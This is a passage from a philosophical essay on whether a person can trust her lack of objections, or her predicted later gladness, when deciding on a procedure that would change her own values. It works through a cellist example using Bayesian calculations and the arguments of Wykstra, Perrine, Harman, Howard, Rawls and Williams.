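Philosophers of religion have examined this condition closely. William Rowe argued that God would have no justification for permitting certain evils, such as the suffering of a fawn burned in a forest fire, partly because people can reflect on the fawn at length without finding any good that its suffering serves. Wykstra (1984), in *The Humean obstacle to evidential arguments from suffering*, replied with a general condition. In the version that *Evidential Arguments from Evil* quotes, a person who sees no X may say "it appears there is no X" only if they can reasonably believe that they would probably have had access to X if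 it existed. Wykstra denied that we could expect to see God's reasons. The condition also applies outside theology, where X could be an objection to losing one's love of music.

Wykstra's original wording also mentions the use that people have made of their faculties, which matters for the cellist. She can remember her promise to her niece, so she would pass a test only of whether she *could* notice the objection. But she spent the evening thinking about tournaments and never thought about the spring.

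Perrine, in *On An Epistemic Cornerstone of Skeptical Theism*, restates the condition in terms of probability. Let *H* be a hypothesis and *e* some evidence for it. Perrine is interested in evidence strong enough to take someone reasonably from a probability of 0.5 or less for *H* to 0.99 or more. To be justified in thinking that *e* is as strong as this, a person must be justified in thinking that

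P(*e* | not *H*) < 0.5.

For the cellist, *H* is the hypothesis that the change is harmless, and *e* is the fact that she looked for an objection and found none. She therefore needs, at a minimum, reason to believe that if the change were bad, she would more likely than not have found something. If she began with a probability of 0.5 for *H*, she would reach 0.99 only if her search missed at most about one bad change in a hundred.

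Some philosophers reject the condition, partly because it conflicts with a popular view that if something seems true to us, we have some justification for believing it unless we have grounds for doubt. The cellist could appeal to this view by saying that the procedure seems harmless to her and that she knows of no reason to be suspicious. Perrine agrees that the condition and the popular view conflict, but he would give up the popular view. Even if that view were true, it would help the cellist little. A procedure can fail to seem harmful without seeming harmless, and after one distracted evening she can only report that this one doesn't seem harmful. She also has grounds for doubt, because she knows how little thought she has given it.

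Finding no objection is still some evidence that there is none. On one standard definition, which Perrine discusses, *e* is evidence for *H* whenever it makes *H* more probable. If two people draw cards from a pack and one turns over the ace of spades, the chance that the other holds the eight of hearts rises from 1/52 to 1/51, so by this definition the ace is evidence for the eight. Almost any search for objections meets this lenient standard, provided it is at least slightly better at finding them in bad changes than in harmless ones. The cellist needs to know how much better the search is.

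### A quick look and a thorough search

Some invented figures make the difference plain. Suppose that before she searches, the cellist puts the probability that the change is bad at 0.3. A quick look would turn up an objection in 40 per cent of the cases in which such a change is bad. It would also turn one up in 5 per cent of harmless cases, when she takes fright at something that doesn't matter. Let *B* stand for "the change is bad" and *N* for "she finds no objection". By Bayes' rule,

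P(*B* | *N*) = P(*N* | *B*) × P(*B*) / [P(*N* | *B*) × P(*B*) + P(*N* | not *B*) × P(not *B*)]

= (0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.7)

= 0.18 / 0.845, or about 0.21.

The quick look has lowered the probability from 0.3 to 0.21. It would have missed most bad changes, so it fails Perrine's condition. Now suppose that she searches thoroughly, in a way that would catch 95 per cent of bad changes, with the same rate of false alarms. If she finds nothing this time, the probability that the change is bad is

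(0.05 × 0.3) / (0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.7) = 0.015 / 0.68, or about 0.02.

In both cases she could truthfully tell her husband that she had looked for an objection and not found one.

The cellist can't make a quick search thorough by repeating it. Jaynes observes that one could write many computer programs in which a complicated rule fixes the time of every event, yet the results show all the usual statistical signs of randomness. An experimenter who did not know the rule would have almost no chance of discovering it by collecting more of the same data, and might announce that there was none. Likewise, if the cellist asks herself "do I mind?" every evening for a week, she will probably overlook her niece every time. She would do better to go through her diary for the coming year, ask the other members of the quartet what they would lose, and talk to people who have had the procedure.

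She might estimate a figure such as 40 per cent by looking back at the changes in her life that she now considers mistakes and counting how many had worried her beforehand. If two out of five had, her worries missed most of the mistakes. Her true rate of detection may be even lower, because a change that also altered her standards would not appear on her list of mistakes.

### Accepting, refusing and waiting

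What she should do also depends on what is at stake. Suppose that accepting a bad change would cost her 100, accepting a harmless one would gain her 10, and refusing would leave her at zero. The expected value of accepting is the average of the two results, weighted by their probabilities. After the quick look it is roughly

0.21 × (−100) + 0.79 × 10 = −13,

and after the thorough search it is roughly

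0.02 × (−100) + 0.98 × 10 = +8.

| What the cellist has done | Probability that the change is bad | Expected value of accepting |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.30 | −23 |
| Quick look, nothing found | 0.21 | −13 |
| Thorough search, nothing found | 0.02 | +8 |

After the quick look she has some evidence that the change is harmless, and she rightly believes that it probably is, at odds of nearly four to one. She should still refuse, because with these stakes accepting makes sense only if the probability that the change is bad is below one in eleven. Her search would have to catch about 78 per cent of bad changes to bring the probability that low.

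*Uncertain preferences in rational decision* (2020) makes a similar point about someone who is unsure of her own wishes. A woman named Katherine doesn't know whether she wants another child. Even if she thinks she probably does, acting on that preference may be unwise if it would be weak and the opposite preference would be strong.

The loss of 100 assumes that a bad change is permanent. If the clinic could reverse a bad change after a month, so that the cellist lost only 5, accepting would be worth about 7 even after the quick look. But somebody has to ask for the reversal, and after the broad version of the procedure, which changes her standards along with her tastes, the chess player never will, so the change would last even if the clinic could easily undo it. For a proper trial, the clinic would have to restore the cellist on a fixed date whatever the chess player wanted, and the cellist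 would have to agree to this in advance, much as Odysseus did with his crew.

She could also wait. *Uncertain preferences in rational decision* cites a theorem, published by the statistician I. J. Good in 1967, that gathering more information before deciding raises expected value if doing so has no drawbacks and the information could change the decision. Suppose that after the quick look she puts off the appointment and searches thoroughly, accepting only if she again finds nothing. If the chance that the thorough search misses a problem doesn't depend on whether the quick look missed it, this plan has an expected value of about 6.4. Accepting tonight has an expected value of −13 and refusing for ever has a value of 0, so she should wait unless the delay itself would lower the plan's value by more than 6.4.

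Waiting doesn't stay valuable indefinitely. Once the thorough search has found nothing, accepting is worth about 7.6. Even an adviser who could tell her for certain whether the change was bad would raise this only to about 9.8. If further delay would lose her more than that 2.2 gain, she should stop searching and accept. The calculation also assumes that what she learns while waiting does not change her values. A month as a chess player would be informative, but it would not be free information in Good's sense, because it might change the standards she was going to judge it by.

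### Whether ignorance also counts against refusing

The cellist could reply that she doesn't know that refusing is harmless either. Perhaps she is worn out, and another ten years in the quartet will make her miserable. If her ignorance is no reason to accept, it seems to be no reason to refuse either, and then she has no reason to favour caution.

She is right that ignorance alone favours neither choice. The calculation favoured refusing because the possible loss was ten times as large as the possible gain. If a bad change meant a loss of 10 and a harmless one a gain of 100, accepting after the same quick look would be worth about 77. She is also right that refusing may involve a loss, which the calculation set at zero. If staying in the quartet meant a loss of 20, accepting at −13 would be better. So a fair search has to look for objections to keeping her present life as well as to leaving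 it.

The agent would be wrong to infer that, because she doesn't *know*, she has no basis for a judgment. In *Could Anything Be Right?* Yudkowsky recalls believing, when he was younger, that he knew nothing about morality, so that for all he knew it might require the extermination of the human species. He came to think that this belief was inconsistent. He borrows an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson, in which someone who believes that "beavers" live in deserts, are pure white and weigh 300 pounds has no beliefs about beavers at all, not even mistaken ones. A person has to be right about part of a subject before they can be ignorant of the rest. Someone who knew nothing about good and bad couldn't even recommend thinking it over, since they would have no reason to expect thought to do better than a Ouija board.

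The cellist is far from this condition. She knows that it is bad to let down a child who relies on her, that exhaustion passes more often than people expect, and that people sometimes regret decisions they made in February. This is limited knowledge, but it is enough for rough probabilities. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* likewise recommends using one's best judgment under immense uncertainty in general, instead of suspending it.

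A related complaint is that refusing every change one cannot prove harmless would rule out much of ordinary life. University, a year abroad and a first serious friendship all change what people care about, and nobody can show beforehand that they will do no harm.

But the argument doesn't require proof. Suppose a student puts the probability that going to university will change her for the worse at 0.02, with a loss of 50 if it does and a gain of 30 if it does not. The expected value of going is then about 28, without any special search for objections. She has good reason to set the probability so low. Many people have gone before her, including some who share her present values and can tell her what became of them. Much of the change in her will come from learning something, and the rest will happen over several years, during which she can notice that she dislikes what is happening and come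 home. Staying where she is would not preserve her present preferences either, because people who never leave their village also change between eighteen and forty.

This defence doesn't cover everything called education. If the student goes to a religious sect's residential course where she may not contact her friends and the teachers treat doubt as a fault, she loses the later chances to object that made university safe, so she has to rely much more on looking for objections before she goes.

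### If badness depends on attitudes

The argument relies on the assumption that whether a change is bad depends on something other than what the speaker knows this evening. Whether this assumption is true is a question in metaethics, the study of what evaluative claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true.

If badness is wholly independent of anyone's attitudes, as some moral realists believe, a change can be bad even though the cellist sees no objection to it. But this kind of realism can also make her search for objections useless. *Alienation and meta-ethics* points out that on some realist views, what a person should do might have nothing to do with anything human beings care about. Her overriding duty might be to maximise the amount of helium. If badness were like that, the cellist would be no more likely to find an objection to a bad change than to a harmless one, and her search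 would leave the probability at 0.3, however long she spent on it. To learn anything from looking into her own mind, a realist has to believe that her attitudes respond, at least roughly, to what is good and bad.

The argument also holds if a bad change is one that conflicts with the cellist's idealized values, meaning what she would value if she knew more and reasoned better. Badness then depends on a mind, but Jaynes's warning still applies, because a fact can depend on a mind without that mind knowing it. *The Meaning of Right* compares value with arithmetic. Imagine creatures who see at a glance what remainder any group of objects leaves when divided by five, without knowing how they do it. No physical tag on a group of seventeen objects reads "2", but 2 is still the correct answer, and a creature who said 3 would be wrong. Yudkowsky holds that what a person means by "right" includes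 the arguments that would sway them if they heard them, so their present values are only an approximation. The cellist hasn't heard all the arguments, so having no objection this evening does not tell her what she would think if she had heard them.

The hard case is the simpler view that calling a change bad just reports that one disapproves of it now. On this view, the cellist's inference is valid. If she doesn't disapprove of the procedure, it isn't bad, and the violinist's telephone call makes it bad by causing her to disapprove. It is then unclear what she could still be uncertain about.

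She might be uncertain about the procedure, since she has not realised that it will spoil her coaching. But this makes no difference if all that counts is her attitude to the procedure as she now pictures it. *Value uncertainty* gives the example of Alan, who values not eating refried beans because they look like sewage, but would reverse this value if he tried them. On the simple view, Alan is not mistaken about the beans. One can amend the view so that a change is bad if she would disapprove of it *once she knew what it did*. She can then be wrong again, but the amendment already moves the view towards idealized values.

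She might instead be uncertain about her own attitude. *Uncertain preferences in rational decision* argues that people can be unsure what they prefer, and that this uncertainty should affect their decisions in the same way as uncertainty about the world. One of its arguments is that if someone's preference slowly gives way to its opposite, at some point they can't reasonably be sure which of the two they have. A cellist whose love of music has been fading may have reached that point. On the simple view, "I do not know whether the change is bad" then means "I do not know whether I disapprove of it", and someone can disapprove without noticing it. So the original argument also applies when she is ignorant of her own attitude.

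How much room this leaves for error depends on what disapproval is. If it is a feeling, like a sudden chill, she could hardly overlook it. Her search would meet Wykstra's condition easily, and finding nothing would be nearly conclusive evidence that she does not disapprove. If it is a disposition, such as a readiness to choose one thing over another, she could easily overlook it. She might not discover her disapproval until she tried to sell the cello and found that she could not let the buyer take it.

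She may also have no attitude to discover. In the discussion of *We Don't Know Our Own Values*, one contributor remarks that to speak of learning about something implies that there is a fact to learn, but that whether there is such a fact is a separate question. If the cellist has never considered anything like the clinic's offer, perhaps she neither approves nor disapproves of it. The simple view then implies that the change is not bad, and she would be right that there is nothing to disapprove of. But the philosopher Charles Taylor held that the way people interpret their emotions and the desires connected with them partly makes those emotions and desires what they are. If he is right, thinking the offer over might create the disapproval she was looking for. On the simple view, anyone could then keep a change from being bad by taking care not to think about it, which is a strong reason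 to doubt that the view is a good guide to action.

The simple view has another problem. In *Can We Change Values?*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, the economist Robin Hanson tells the philosopher Agnes Callard that our minds are full of material that got there hastily and without careful thought, and that we should wonder about all of it. If badness is nothing more than present disapproval, the cellist can wonder where her disapproval came from, but not whether it is mistaken. Those who reject realism and still want to call some of her attitudes mistaken need to explain what the mistake is. Carlsmith, writing about ethics without objective moral facts, observes that anti-realists have not yet explained how a person's way of deciding could be "wrong". Appealing to idealized values is one attempt to explain this.

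Two other forms of anti-realism, error theory and noncognitivism, need separate treatment. Error theorists hold that moral claims are meant to state facts but never do, because there are no moral facts. They will agree that the procedure isn't morally bad, but they would say the same about wrecking the niece's audition, and the cellist may still want to know whether the procedure would defeat things she cares about. Noncognitivists hold that moral sentences aren't meant to state facts. On one version, "murder is bad" means something like "murder, boo!", and it is unclear what someone who says they don't know whether to boo could be ignorant of. According to *Value uncertainty*, the philosopher Andrew Sepielli has argued that at least some noncognitivists can make sense of moral uncertainty, while Krister Bykvist and Jonas Olson have argued against this. If Sepielli is right, noncognitivists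 can restate the argument in their own terms. If Bykvist and Olson are right, they can't, but then the cellist can't be uncertain whether the change is bad either, and she can't conclude from her remark to her husband that it is harmless.

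## Why being glad afterwards may be no reason beforehand

If the cellist cannot trust an evening's search for objections, she may prefer to rely on the clinic's promise that the procedure always works and that tomorrow she will be glad she accepted. People regularly rely on predictions like this, often with good results, so anyone who thinks she is making a mistake should be able to explain how her case differs.

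### A paper and a baby

Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, begins with cases in which predicting that one will be glad of a choice seems an excellent guide to making it. In one, she spends an evening working on her paper instead of seeing a film because she will be glad the next day that she did. In another, someone must choose between a job that pays very well but takes eighty hours a week and one that pays enough and leaves time for family. Picturing which choice they would later be glad of seems a sensible way to decide.

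Suppose a fourteen-year-old girl is deciding whether to conceive a child. She knows that motherhood would be easier when she is older, and that a baby now would make it much harder to get a good education. She also knows that she would love the child dearly and would not wish she had waited. If expecting to be glad is enough reason for a philosopher to return to her desk, it seems to be enough reason for this girl to get pregnant, which hardly anybody believes.

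Some predicted gladness should be ignored because it would be mistaken. Harman imagines a drug that would lead her to make ruinous choices and be delighted with them, and an expedition on which misleading evidence would convince her that she had made an important discovery. Nobody who knew this beforehand would take the drug or set out. But the young mother need not be mistaken about anything. She can admit that things would have gone much better overall if she had waited and had a different child, and still prefer that her son exists, because he is the one she loves. This preference seems entirely reasonable. The puzzle is why the girl should not be guided by it beforehand, when she can foresee it.

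### Deferring to one's later self

People who reason that they should do something because they will be glad of it later may be relying on a principle that Harman calls Reflection for Desires. On this principle, a person should already have a preference, and act on it, if she reasonably believes that she will later have it, that it will be reasonable, and that she will then be in no worse a position to know the facts or to judge what is valuable.

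Strictly, the principle applies only to someone who has already decided. Until the cellist decides, she can predict only that she will be glad *if* she accepts, not that she will be glad she accepted. So she could at most use the principle to defend a decision she has already made, which is less than the clinic's advertising suggests.

The principle owes much of its appeal to a similar one about beliefs, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, writes it as

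Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r

where Cr₀ is a person's present degree of confidence, Cr₁ is their confidence at some later time, and the vertical bar means "given that". Suppose the cellist somehow knows that tomorrow she will be 80 per cent confident of rain at the weekend. Then she should be 80 per cent confident now. Tomorrow she will know everything she knows today and will also have seen a newer forecast, so she should treat her later self as an expert.

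Even for beliefs, the rule that a person must defer to their later confidence needs some restriction. Briggs describes a case of David Christensen's in which a drug makes people 99 per cent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who is certain this afternoon that they will take the drug tonight does not thereby have evidence that they can fly. In another case, an agnostic is considering a doctorate at a university where every professor believes that people may choose what to believe. The agnostic expects that studying there would very probably produce a belief in God, but enrolling is not evidence that God exists. Briggs therefore requires a person to defer to their later confidence only if they are certain that they will reach it by responding properly to true evidence.

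The university changes the student's standards of evidence in roughly the way the broad version of the procedure changes the cellist's standards for preferences. If deference fails even for beliefs when the standards change along the way, it would be surprising if it worked for preferences. Reflection for Desires has a safeguard, the condition that one must not be in a worse position to judge, but it is unclear who decides what counts as worse. The cellist will say that a person who no longer cares about music has lost some of her ability to judge a life in music, while the chess player will say that she is at last able to judge a life in chess.

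### Why preferences do not keep one aim

Harman thinks the principle for beliefs may be true, at least in a careful version, but the principle for desires is false. Beliefs always aim at the truth, and whether it rains on Saturday does not depend on who is wondering about it or when, so an earlier believer and a well-placed later one are trying to get the same thing right. Preferences differ because even reasonable ones do not always aim at what is best. The young mother, for example, reasonably prefers something she knows is not best overall.

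What it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom one loves. Between conceiving and looking back, the girl comes to love her son, and this love makes it reasonable for her to prefer that he exists, even if she has learned nothing and become no better a judge. Before she conceives, she has no such love, and expecting to love him later is not a substitute. Her only reasons at that point concern her schooling and maturity, and they weigh against conceiving.

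Being glad afterwards also depends on who one has become. Someone may go through an ordeal and emerge with a character and an understanding of life that they would not give up. They can then reasonably prefer that it happened. But it would have been unreasonable for them to hope for the ordeal beforehand, even if they had known how they would feel afterwards.

Harman applies this to a choice much more like the cellist's. She imagines joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. At present she doesn't mind what other people would call her laziness and wimpiness, and she likes her tendency to challenge authority. The army would make her tough, self-assured and respectful of authority, and would make her value these traits. She grants that enlisting because she will be glad of it may seem like good reasoning, but she thinks it has the same fault as the girl's. Once she is a recruit, it may be reasonable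 for her to prefer having enlisted, even if that preference isn't reasonable for her now, as a civilian deciding whether to enlist.

The example is less clear than the girl's because it combines two kinds of benefit. Most civilians already want to be stronger and better able to look after themselves, so they have a reason to enlist that doesn't depend on predicting that they will be glad they did. The other benefit is respect for authority, and a civilian who enjoys arguing with officials gains no reason to become deferential by learning that she would be content once she was. The broad procedure offers only this second kind of benefit, since the cellist has no present wish that a love of chess would satisfy.

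Harman credits Philip Pettit with the objection that the principle has failed only in cases of love and could still hold elsewhere. Harman replies that once a general principle has turned out false, we have no reason to believe it in the cases we haven't tested. The principle's defenders therefore need an argument for a narrower principle, but Harman's reply doesn't show that they couldn't give one.

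An example from Derek Parfit might help here, because it doesn't involve love. On Thursday, given a choice between a very painful operation on Saturday and a less painful one on Sunday, you would choose Sunday's. Suppose you then wake on Sunday with a clouded memory, and someone tells you that either you had the worse operation yesterday or you are about to have the milder one. You will hope that you had the worse one, because then it would be over. If that hope is reasonable, it is reasonable on Sunday to prefer the worse operation, though it would have been unreasonable on Thursday. However, some philosophers think the hope is irrational, and Harman defends it partly by appealing to the failure of Reflection for Desires, so she cannot also use it as independent evidence that the principle fails.

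Philosophers also disagree about why people's attitudes change in retrospect, and the answer matters for the cellist. According to PhilArchive, Kieran Setiya's *The Ethics of Existence* attributes the change to the moral impact of the child's existence, not to attachment or love. If that is the whole explanation, it covers the young mother but not the recruit or the cellist, whose choices bring nobody into existence. Golub, in *Personal Value, Biographical Identity, and Retrospective Attitudes*, instead uses people's attachments and biographical identity to explain why they often don't wish for a better life that would have been very unlike their own. This explanation fits a recruit who has served for ten years, but it fits the chess player poorly on her first morning, when she has no history in chess to base her identity on.

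Attachment doesn't always make people glad of what led to it, either. The London Review of Books' *The View from Here* discusses philosopher R. Jay Wallace's "affirmation dynamic". When someone unconditionally affirms a person they love or a project that gives their life meaning, the affirmation extends back to whatever made it possible, and they can no longer regret it. But some affirmations are conditional. Wallace can celebrate the firefighter who rescued his children and still deeply regret that his own carelessness started the fire. Similarly, a patient of the clinic might delight in chess and still regret having gone there, so a promise that she will be glad of the procedure has to cover more than her enjoyment of the game.

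### When either choice would leave one glad

Suppose the girl waits. In her twenties she has a son called Tommy, and she knows that he would not exist if she had become a mother at fourteen, so she is glad that she waited. She will therefore be glad of whichever choice she makes, and the same reasoning supports both conceiving now and waiting. Similarly, if the cellist sends the clinic away, she will wake up loving music and be thankful that she refused.

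The girl can predict that she will be glad whether she conceives now or waits, so the same reasoning supports two incompatible conclusions and must be wrong in at least one direction. Harman argues that this symmetry is not the only problem. The contradiction disappears if the girl concludes only that either choice would be reasonable. People do talk this way about choices that will please them either way, and say that one can't go wrong. But the girl can go wrong, because her life will go so much better if she waits that conceiving now would be unreasonable, and an ordinary fourteen-year-old can see this. Even the weaker conclusion that conceiving now is reasonable doesn't follow from her future gladness, and the symmetry does not explain why.

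An agent who would be glad of either choice can't decide by asking which would make her *more* glad. Suppose Mary has four children and is only just managing to support them and keep up her career. A fifth child would leave her and the other four considerably worse off. If she has the baby, she will find it unbearable to imagine that child not existing. If she doesn't, she will be mildly satisfied that she decided prudently. Love produces stronger preferences than prudence does, so by this test Mary should have the fifth child, though she knows she should not.

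Caspar Hare suggested a simpler diagnosis to Harman, that no one can justify an action by a fact that depends on their doing it. This would explain what is wrong with the girl's reasoning, since she will love her son only if she conceives him. But Harman will also be glad she worked on her paper only if she works on it, so Hare's rule seems to make that reasoning bad too, and it was supposed to be good. Harman herself replied that there might be cases in which a person should do something even though they will prefer not to have done it, whether or not they do it. Hare's rule could not explain what was wrong with relying on that preference, because it would not depend on the choice.

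Such a case would require what Harman calls a reasonable aversion, the reverse of a reasonable attachment. A person would do the right thing, with the best results, and yet reasonably wish they had not. The obvious candidate is someone who does right and suffers torture for it. But if the torture was necessary to save the person's child, it is hard to believe they could reasonably wish they had acted differently. Harman leaves open whether reasonable aversions exist, and therefore whether people should do whatever they would reasonably be glad to have done and would reasonably regret not doing. None of her other cases refutes that principle.

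### Whether deafness is worse

Harman's most disputed example concerns the parents of a deaf baby she calls Stevie. If they decline a cochlear implant, deafness will shape his friendships, interests and character. They will come to love the man he becomes and will not wish he had been someone completely different. Harman considers this later preference reasonable, but she also believes that the parents should choose the implant, because deafness closes off important possibilities and the distinctive experiences of deaf culture do not outweigh the loss.

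Stevie's case supports a stronger claim than the fourteen-year-old mother's. Her choice was better for her son in one respect, since he would otherwise not have existed, whereas Stevie would have existed either way. If both Stevie and his parents would have been better off had he been able to hear, then once he is grown, his parents reasonably prefer an outcome that is worse in every way they ought to care about.

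Harman uses this to answer an argument that some deaf adults make. A deaf woman is glad that nobody cured her, and she thinks others should share this preference about her life. She infers that they should have shared it when she was a baby and, since she is not a special case, that nobody should cure any deaf baby. The inference about her infancy is mistaken. Her friends have reason to value her deafness because it has shaped the person they know, but it had not yet shaped the baby. So a parent can choose an implant without implying that deaf adults should wish they could hear.

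Howard rejects the assumption that it is worse to be deaf. Deafness may rule some lives out or make them harder to achieve, but that doesn't show that those lives are better than the ones it makes possible. Parents also have to consider that an implant can help a profoundly deaf person perceive speech but doesn't give them ordinary hearing. On this view, a mother who declines the implant because she expects to be glad she did may be making the right decision for a bad reason. She could equally well predict that she would be glad of the implant, and that prediction would be no better as an argument for the surgery.

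Both philosophers therefore reject the inference from later gladness, and they need not agree about deafness to do so. Harman can refute Reflection for Desires by showing only that Stevie's parents are not obliged to prefer leaving him deaf. But her further conclusion, that one can reasonably prefer what is worse in every way that should matter, requires deafness to be worse. If Howard is right about deafness, she would need another example to support that conclusion.

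### Approval that comes from the change itself

The young mother's gladness is at least a response to her son. The clinic produced the chess player's approval, and could have made the player approve of counting gravel instead.

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, imagines two people in full possession of their reason who hold different religious or philosophical beliefs. A psychological process could convert each of them to the other's view against their wishes, and in time both would conscientiously accept their new beliefs. He thinks we still may not subject them to it. The exchange of views is telling because, if the two views contradict each other, at most one of the converts ends up with a true belief, yet both approve.

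Rawls, like Gerald Dworkin, gives later acceptance some weight, as a limit on what people may do to someone who cannot look after their own good. Those who intervene must be able to argue that this person, once able to reason, would accept the decision. Rawls also requires that the person's reason and will have evidently failed or be absent, and that the intervention respect principles of justice and whatever is known of the person's more permanent aims. Without these requirements, he says, the prospect of later consent would license "assaults on one's convictions and character".

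These requirements restrain other people, so they would stop the cellist's husband from having her treated in her sleep but would not stop her from volunteering.

Howard retells the story with a psychiatrist who wants to use shock therapy to change a patient's philosophical belief. The psychiatrist says this is permissible because the patient will be glad afterwards, but can explain her gladness only by saying that she will have had the treatment. Howard calls this a bad form of bootstrapping. The psychiatrist needs to show that the patient's gladness would be justified, and has only said what would cause it.

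But Howard also thinks that Rawls dismisses the patient's approval too quickly, because all values have causes. People care about what they do because of their parents, their friends, their bodies and the places where they grew up. A woman who loves mathematics because of a teacher she had at eleven can still explain what is good about mathematics. For Howard, whether the patient's approval counts depends on how the treatment led to it. If her values developed over time after the treatment, and she can defend them without mentioning it, the treatment's causal role doesn't discredit them.

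This reply works for many ordinary changes, including most of education, but it doesn't obviously work for the broad procedure. The chess player can sincerely give reasons for what she loves, such as the beauty of a rook ending. But if the clinic had made her love counting gravel, it could also have made her eloquent about that. To trust her reasons, we would need to know that she would have stopped approving if they had been bad.

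Bernard Williams's *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005) raises the same difficulty about governments. Williams defends what he calls the critical theory principle, that people's acceptance of a justification for coercive power does not count if that same power produced the acceptance. A state therefore cannot show that it is legitimate by pointing to subjects it has drilled into agreeing. He thinks the principle is sound but hard to apply, because one has to decide when power has "produced" an attitude in the relevant sense.

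The clinic does not coerce the cellist, so the principle applies to her only by analogy. Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, makes the analogy closer by reading the principle as a test of how people form their beliefs. The test excludes circular justifications, in which a power produces the belief that it is justified. Aytac argues that this circularity can exist without domination. People may accept a government's justification because its power over another group has become part of their own social identity, though nobody is coercing them. For Aytac, this makes the principle a poor test of whether a state dominates its subjects. It also means that the clinic's patients could fail the test even though they all came freely.

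Aytac quotes an earlier remark by Williams that if someone discovers they accept a moral claim only because of another person's power, they have no reason to go on accepting it. This is plausible for a moral claim but less so for a liking. The chess player who learns how she came to love chess can reasonably carry on playing. But if she tells other musicians that the procedure must be good because she approves of it, Williams's remark applies to her directly.

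### The clown, and the futures on both sides

Howard takes a harsher example from the writer A. J. Liebling. An old clown, one of the last of the Fratellini family, explained on French television why there were so few good young clowns. When he was a child, his father had broken his legs so that he would walk comically, and the clown blessed him for it. He complained that people now disapproved of that sort of thing. The father could have predicted his son's gratitude quite reliably, especially if he had been through the same training himself, but he plainly should not have broken his son's legs.

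Howard's explanation relies on Jon Elster's idea of an adaptive preference, which a person forms without realising it in response to having fewer options. A boy with broken legs may come to love clowning for its own sake, or he may persuade himself that he loves it, because he can do little else. The father cannot tell in advance which kind of gladness his son would feel, and the second would be mere acceptance of a bad situation. He can see this even if he believes that clowning is the best profession, because the point of breaking the legs is to narrow the boy's life to clowning.

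Howard says that Stevie's mother may reasonably deny that leaving her son deaf would narrow his life in this way. She can expect him to pursue as wide a range of worthwhile plans as a child with an implant, and she can blame many of the obstacles on how society treats deaf people. This will not satisfy someone who agrees with Harman that deafness closes off important possibilities, so the two philosophers' disagreement about deafness leads them to disagree about which preferences are adaptive.

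Howard proposes comparing the attitudes a person would have in all the relevant futures, rather than predicting only the attitude that would follow from one choice. On this view, a decision on someone's behalf has good support if they would reasonably be glad of it and would reasonably have regretted the alternative. Howard thinks the example of the paper seemed so convincing only because we tacitly assumed that Harman would regret going to the film. Suppose the alternative had been an evening with an old friend. Harman would have been glad of either choice, so her gladness about the paper would not show that working was best. Neither evening would have changed who she was, so the problem with relying on later gladness is not limited to choices that change a person's character.

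The results vary from case to case. Milo, the bored boy in the children's book *The Phantom Tollbooth*, wishes he were out of school when he is in it and in school when he is out.

| Choice | Attitude if it is made | Attitude if it is not made | Result of comparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working on the paper instead of seeing a film | Glad | Regret | Supports working |
| Milo going to school | Regret | Regret | No guidance |
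| Leaving Stevie without an implant | Glad | Glad | No guidance |
| Breaking the young clown's legs | Glad, but perhaps adaptively | Glad | Supports leaving them alone |
| The cellist having the broad procedure | Glad, because the clinic ensures it | Glad | No support for accepting |

Even if being glad afterwards gives no guidance on which option to choose, one of the options may still be wrong. Some deaf advocates think that giving Stevie an implant would be wrong even though he would be glad of it. Howard treats whether they are right as an open question that has to be settled on other grounds.

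The comparison is a clear improvement, but it settles less in the clown's case than it seems to. The boy would be glad either way, and only the suspicion that one of his attitudes would be adaptive favours one option over the other. The difficulty is sharper if we imagine a second clinic that secretly treats everyone who turns the first one down, so that they wake up regretting their refusal. The cellist would now be glad if she accepted and sorry if she refused, which is the pattern that is supposed to favour accepting. Howard can answer, surely rightly, that such regret would not be *reasonable*, but then the comparison depends on a prior account of which attitudes are reasonable, and it cannot supply one.

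Howard and Harman also disagree about where to place the burden of proof. Harman thinks the fact that someone will be glad they acted is normally a good reason to think they should act. She thinks this reason can be defeated, for example when the gladness comes from love for a particular person or from being unable to identify with who one would otherwise have been. Howard objects that this rules out many of the decisions parents most want help with. A child who learns the piano may grow into someone who can't imagine life without it, and on Harman's view the child's gratitude then no longer counts. Howard would count it, but only alongside the attitudes in the other futures, and thinks we should always be suspicious of a prediction of gladness on its own.

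Whether Harman or Howard is right makes little difference to a cellist considering the broad procedure. The clinic would have designed her later self to be glad, which Harman would count as a defeater and Howard as producing a tie.

### What approval is worth as evidence

The disagreement is partly about evidence, and a small calculation shows what it depends on. Suppose, as before, that the cellist thinks the change has a 0.3 probability of being bad. "Bad" here has to mean something other than "such that she will disapprove", or her approval would not be evidence of anything.

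Guaranteed approval would leave the 0.3 unchanged, and so does approval that is merely very likely either way. If it is 98 per cent likely whether the change is good or bad, then the probability that the change is bad, given that she approves, is

(0.98 × 0.3) / (0.98 × 0.3 + 0.98 × 0.7) = 0.294 / 0.98 = 0.3.

Now suppose that approval is 90 per cent likely after a good change and 40 per cent likely after a bad one. The probability becomes

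(0.4 × 0.3) / (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.7) = 0.12 / 0.75 = 0.16.

In this second case approval is less common overall, at 75 per cent, but it roughly halves the probability that the change is bad. The strength of approval as evidence depends on how much more likely it is after a good change than after a bad one. A clinic that advertises only its 98 per cent satisfaction rate leaves out this comparison, which its customers need.

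| Approval after a good change | Approval after a bad change | Probability bad if she approves | Probability bad if she does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 98% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 98% | 90% | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| 90% | 40% | 0.16 | 0.72 |

The middle row describes a change that nearly everyone approves of, whether it is good or bad. The cellist can learn almost nothing from approval, but disapproval would be alarming because the change makes approval so likely. This gives some support to Howard's attention to regret, since regret can be informative even when approval is not.

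All these figures describe what she could conclude from her approval *once she had it*. This evening she has only a forecast, and a forecast may add nothing. In the last row, she already expects to approve with a probability of 0.75. If the clinic tells her that three patients in four approve, she learns nothing new and should stay at 0.3. The possible later results average out to the same figure:

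0.75 × 0.16 + 0.25 × 0.72 = 0.30.

To get down to 0.16 tonight, she would need reliable news that she in particular will approve, from someone who isn't just assuming the change is good. If she predicts her approval because the procedure seems fine to her now, she is counting her present opinion twice.

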